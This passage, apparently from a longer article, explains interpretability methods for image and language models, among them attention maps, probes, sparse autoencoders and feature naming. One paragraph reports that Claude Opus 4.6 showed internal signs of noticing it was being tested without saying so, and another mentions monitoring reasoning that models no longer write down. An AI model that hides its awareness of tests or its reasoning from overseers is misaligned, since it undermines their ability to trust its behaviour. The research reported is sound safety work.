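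Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to perfect visualizations. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and the visualizations show exactly which images produce the lowest and highest values. For any rule that predicts activations from these visualizations, and for any neural network unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some input. Always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the visualizations can't guarantee better predictions than that guess. They also can't guarantee a correct answer to whether a new photograph's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

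This result concerns the worst case. Visualizations may still often be informative about the networks people actually train, as the noodles were. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using them to explore but not to confirm, and always together with other methods.

Any picture offered as an explanation of a model is the model's response to one unusual input. The explanation becomes testable when it predicts what the model does with ordinary inputs. A company could, for example, train a chatbot to draw a contented robot whenever a user asks for a self-portrait, without changing anything else the chatbot does.

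### Looking inside an image model

Researchers can inspect an image model at more points than a classifier, because its text encoder and image network are separate. They can use three methods to trace the prompt through both.

**Attention maps** show which words influence which parts of the picture. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that in Stable Diffusion the prompt reaches the image network through cross-attention. At each step, the network computes a vector q for every region of the unfinished picture and a vector k for every word. The weight of word j in region i is

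exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the words. The weights in a region add up to 1, and plotting one word's weight in every region gives a map. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, single out a study by Tang and colleagues, who analysed where in the picture different words take effect, as one of the few that aim purely at interpreting how Stable Diffusion generates.

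Such maps could help with the reversed charity scene. Suppose an open model receives "a Black doctor treating white children" and draws a white doctor. If "white" has a weight of 0.4 on the doctor's face and "Black" only 0.1, and the pattern recurs across many seeds, the model has probably attached the adjectives to the wrong people. If "Black" has the larger weight and the face is still white, a learned association becomes a more likely explanation.

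An attention map doesn't show what information a word's vector carries. The text encoder has already mixed the words, so the vector for "doctor" contains some information from the "Black" before it, and the image network can use that without giving "Black" itself much weight. A better test is to raise the weight of "Black" on the doctor's face, keep the seed fixed, and count how often the face changes.

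**Pictures from intermediate layers** show how the text encoder builds up its representation of a prompt. The encoder that Braunstein and colleagues studied has 12 layers, each of which revises the numbers for every word. The image network normally receives only the final numbers, but a researcher can have it draw from the numbers after an earlier layer, such as the ninth. Suppose the charity prompt gives a Black doctor in 60% of pictures drawn from the ninth layer but only 15% of those drawn from the last. The final layers would then have weakened or lost something that was available earlier, which no experiment with prompts alone could reveal.

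This method has a weakness similar to the one Geirhos and colleagues found. The image network was trained to draw from finished text representations, so numbers from an earlier layer are unfamiliar input. If they contain little information it can use, the network will draw whatever it tends to draw without a prompt. A portrait of a woman generated from the second layer might then look like an early idea of the subject when it is only a default. Generating images from the same layer with several unrelated prompts would show whether the portrait depends on the prompt.

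**Sparse autoencoders** try to break activations down into features that people can name. An autoencoder is a small additional network that converts an activation vector x into a list h and back again:

h = S(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_rec = W_dec h + b_dec

The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and S sets most of the entries in h to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x_rec as close to x as possible while keeping h sparse. Each column of W_dec is then a direction that belongs to one feature. To turn feature i up or down, a researcher changes its entry from h_i to a new value h_i′ and adds the difference to the original vector:

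x′ = x + (h_i′ − h_i) × d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction. The model then continues with x′ in place of x.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the vectors for individual words from many prompts. They then changed selected features and passed the altered vectors to the image network to see whether the pictures changed consistently.

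Suppose one feature is active for "woman", "actress" and "queen", and also for "nurse". A researcher generates 400 pictures of "a nurse", then generates them again with the same seeds and the feature switched off. If the share of women falls from 95% to 60%, the feature contributes to the model's association of nurses with women. The researcher should also switch off other features that are equally active, because any damage to the vector might make the pictures more varied. If switching those off also lowered the share, to 62%, the supposed "woman" feature would have no special role.

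Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *D-Scope* that a feature that looks meaningful does not necessarily give this kind of control over generation. They studied 150 sparse autoencoders from two families of newer diffusion models. To find a feature for a concept, they took the image patches that activated each feature most and compared them with a description of the concept using SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, matches images with text. Their benchmark has 100 concepts in ten contexts each. Some prompts leave the concept open and others explicitly conflict with it, much like neutral and counter-stereotype prompts.

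Choosing features contrastively made the target region match the concept better than direct matching did, but it was not consistently better at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Changes to the rest of the picture matter for evidence as well as for editing, because if switching off a "woman" feature also turns the hospital into an office, the new figure may be a man because the setting changed.

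The gains also come from the best steering strength for each case. Even if ten strengths had no effect, random variation would put the best measured gain about 1.5 standard deviations above zero on average. This raises the gains for both ways of choosing features, so it affects their absolute gains more than the comparison between them. SigLIP 2 both found the features and scored the pictures, so any mistaken association it makes could affect both stages. Human ratings of the pictures would be a useful check.

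### Is the meaning in the text encoder?

If a picture reflects a learned association, that association may come from the text encoder or the image network. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the human-like meaning in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, the ready-made text encoder, and that the diffusion process acts as a "visual decoder".

They used 1,000 nouns for concrete things, such as "bear", for which people had rated 229 attributes from 1 to 5. A bear might get a 5 for being dangerous and a 1 for being lightweight. They gave Stable Diffusion each noun as a prompt, generated 50 samples, and recorded activations in CLIP and at every step of the image network. For each attribute and each recording point they then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the rating from the activations:

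predicted rating = x · β + c

The probe learns β and c from 800 of the nouns, and its error on the other 200 measures how easily the attribute can be read at that point. Braunstein and colleagues repeated this so that each group of 200 nouns was the test set once.

The probes' average error was lowest at the end of CLIP. It was higher throughout the image network, especially at its output, where it rose over the early steps and then levelled off. Still, 99.74% of the probes on the finished output, just before its conversion to pixels, did significantly better than chance, so the meaning hadn't disappeared. Surprisingly for a model that makes pictures, physical attributes such as having corners were harder to predict than non-physical ones such as whether people love the thing.

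The comparison favours CLIP in some ways. People rated the word "bear", not the 50 pictures, and each picture may show a different bear in a different place. A linear probe gives each position in the picture a fixed weight, so it has trouble with an object whose position varies between pictures. Braunstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why size is hard to read from the output. A larger error can therefore mean that the network holds the information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read, rather than that it has less information.

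On another of their measurements, the image network's output did best and CLIP did worst. For each pair of attributes, such as being heavy and being bigger than a car, they checked whether the two were related in the human ratings and whether they were related in the probes. The ratings and the probes matched on 64.8% of pairs for CLIP, 70.9% for the middle of the image network and 75.8% for its output. CLIP is still better at keeping related attributes apart, as Braunstein and colleagues stress.

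The study also can't show where a stereotype about nurses comes from. "Is it a specific gender?" and "Is it a person?" were among the few attributes that the probes failed to predict reliably from CLIP's output, probably because nearly all the nouns had the same rating on each. Even if CLIP's output for "nurse" contained no information about gender, the decoder could still draw mostly women because of its own training.

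The probes show only that the information is present. To show that CLIP determines what the image network draws, researchers would have to change the relevant direction in CLIP's output and see whether the pictures change, or train the same image network with a different text encoder. The second experiment would also isolate CLIP's contribution to amplification, which Seshadri and colleagues could not do.

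### Naming a feature

With internal methods, someone still has to decide what a unit or feature responds to. A well-known example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of the classifier Inception-V1. "Feature Visualization" (2017) described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars, and presented this as a sign that interpreting single neurons may be the wrong approach. Researchers came to call such neurons polysemantic, and many concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neuron to save space.

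Cammarata, who had helped promote that view, withdrew it in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours, then took about five seconds to notice that cats' faces and car fronts seen at an angle, which activate the same unit, are both V-shaped. The unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face does not activate it.

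The network was the same under both descriptions. The new description is better because it covers cases that "cats and cars" would not have predicted. But someone who looks for a common element in a mixed set of pictures will often find one. A fair test would be to write down predictions for new pictures, such as slices of pizza, open books and cats with folded ears, before measuring the activations.

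Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. It estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in a large language model have one main job, with the caveat that the figure depends on what counts as one thing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines "one thing" too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work an important update but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

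A label can also accurately describe what activates a feature but omit the feature's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that makes the word "John" more likely, both for John the Evangelist and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In an image model, a feature that responds to the word "nurse" might add a uniform, a woman or a hospital corridor, and a label based on the prompts would not show which.

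Features found by sparse autoencoders are also hard to name. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and that teams who mapped the same language model got different results.

### How far developers trust these tools

The companies that build the largest models have full access to them, so their use of interpretability is a good guide to how reliable it is. Most of their recent interpretability work is on language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in writing and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They gave higher rewards for more accurate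 reconstructions.

This method works somewhat like a picture-caption loop stopped after one round, and it has a related weakness. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, but does not explicitly reward true ones. The researchers found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. They used the method to examine Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that it had registered that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with independent methods, which is appropriate because the training does not require descriptions to be faithful.

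On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites current safety needs as a reason, including investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that models no longer write down. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have been more tractable, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

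Anthropic's assessment concerns language models, and image models could be easier or harder to interpret. But if a team with full access to its own models does not rely on such tools alone, an outsider should be at least as careful with a single feature found in Stable Diffusion.

### Compared with prompting

Prompting and internal methods need different access and fail in different ways:

| Method | Access | What it can establish | Likely misreading |
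|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A user account | How often the whole system draws something, and what a changed word does | Crediting the wrong component |
| Attention maps | The model's weights | Which regions give a word the most weight | Assuming that the word decided what appears there |
| Pictures from intermediate layers | The model's weights | What the image network can draw from an unfinished text representation | Taking a default for an early version of the idea |
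| Probes | Weights and labelled examples | That information is present | Assuming that the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights, many recorded activations and computing time | Whether changing a feature changes the picture | Trusting the feature's name |

Prompting can also provide causal evidence. If a researcher changes one word, keeps the same seeds and gets different pictures, the change in wording caused the difference. An internal intervention can also show which part of the network the effect passes through. An attention map or a probe does not show this unless the researcher also changes the attention weights or activations it describes.

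Prompting covers more than an internal study does, because it works on every system that accepts prompts and its results include the effects of filters and memory. An internal study covers one network, so a study of the image model could miss a prompt rewriter that adds a meadow to every farm. Sparse autoencoders also capture only part of what a network represents, so failing to find a feature for a stereotype is weak evidence that the stereotype is absent.

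People outside the company can rarely inspect the internals of a commercial system. OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading image models, so outsiders have to rely on prompts or on what the companies report. If a company gave an auditor visualizations instead of the model, the auditor could not rule out the kind of alteration that Geirhos and colleagues made.

The methods work best together on an open model. Qwen-Image, for example, drew a man in every picture sampled from the IMPLICIT-Bench prompt for a woman mover. More prompts would only confirm the failure. A researcher could instead train a probe to distinguish "woman" from "man" in the text encoder's output for prompts about other occupations, and apply it to the mover prompt. If the probe detected no trace of "woman", the researcher would first suspect the text encoder. If it detected "woman" clearly, the researcher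 could strengthen the probe's "woman" direction, keep the same seeds, and count how many movers became women while still carrying their boxes.
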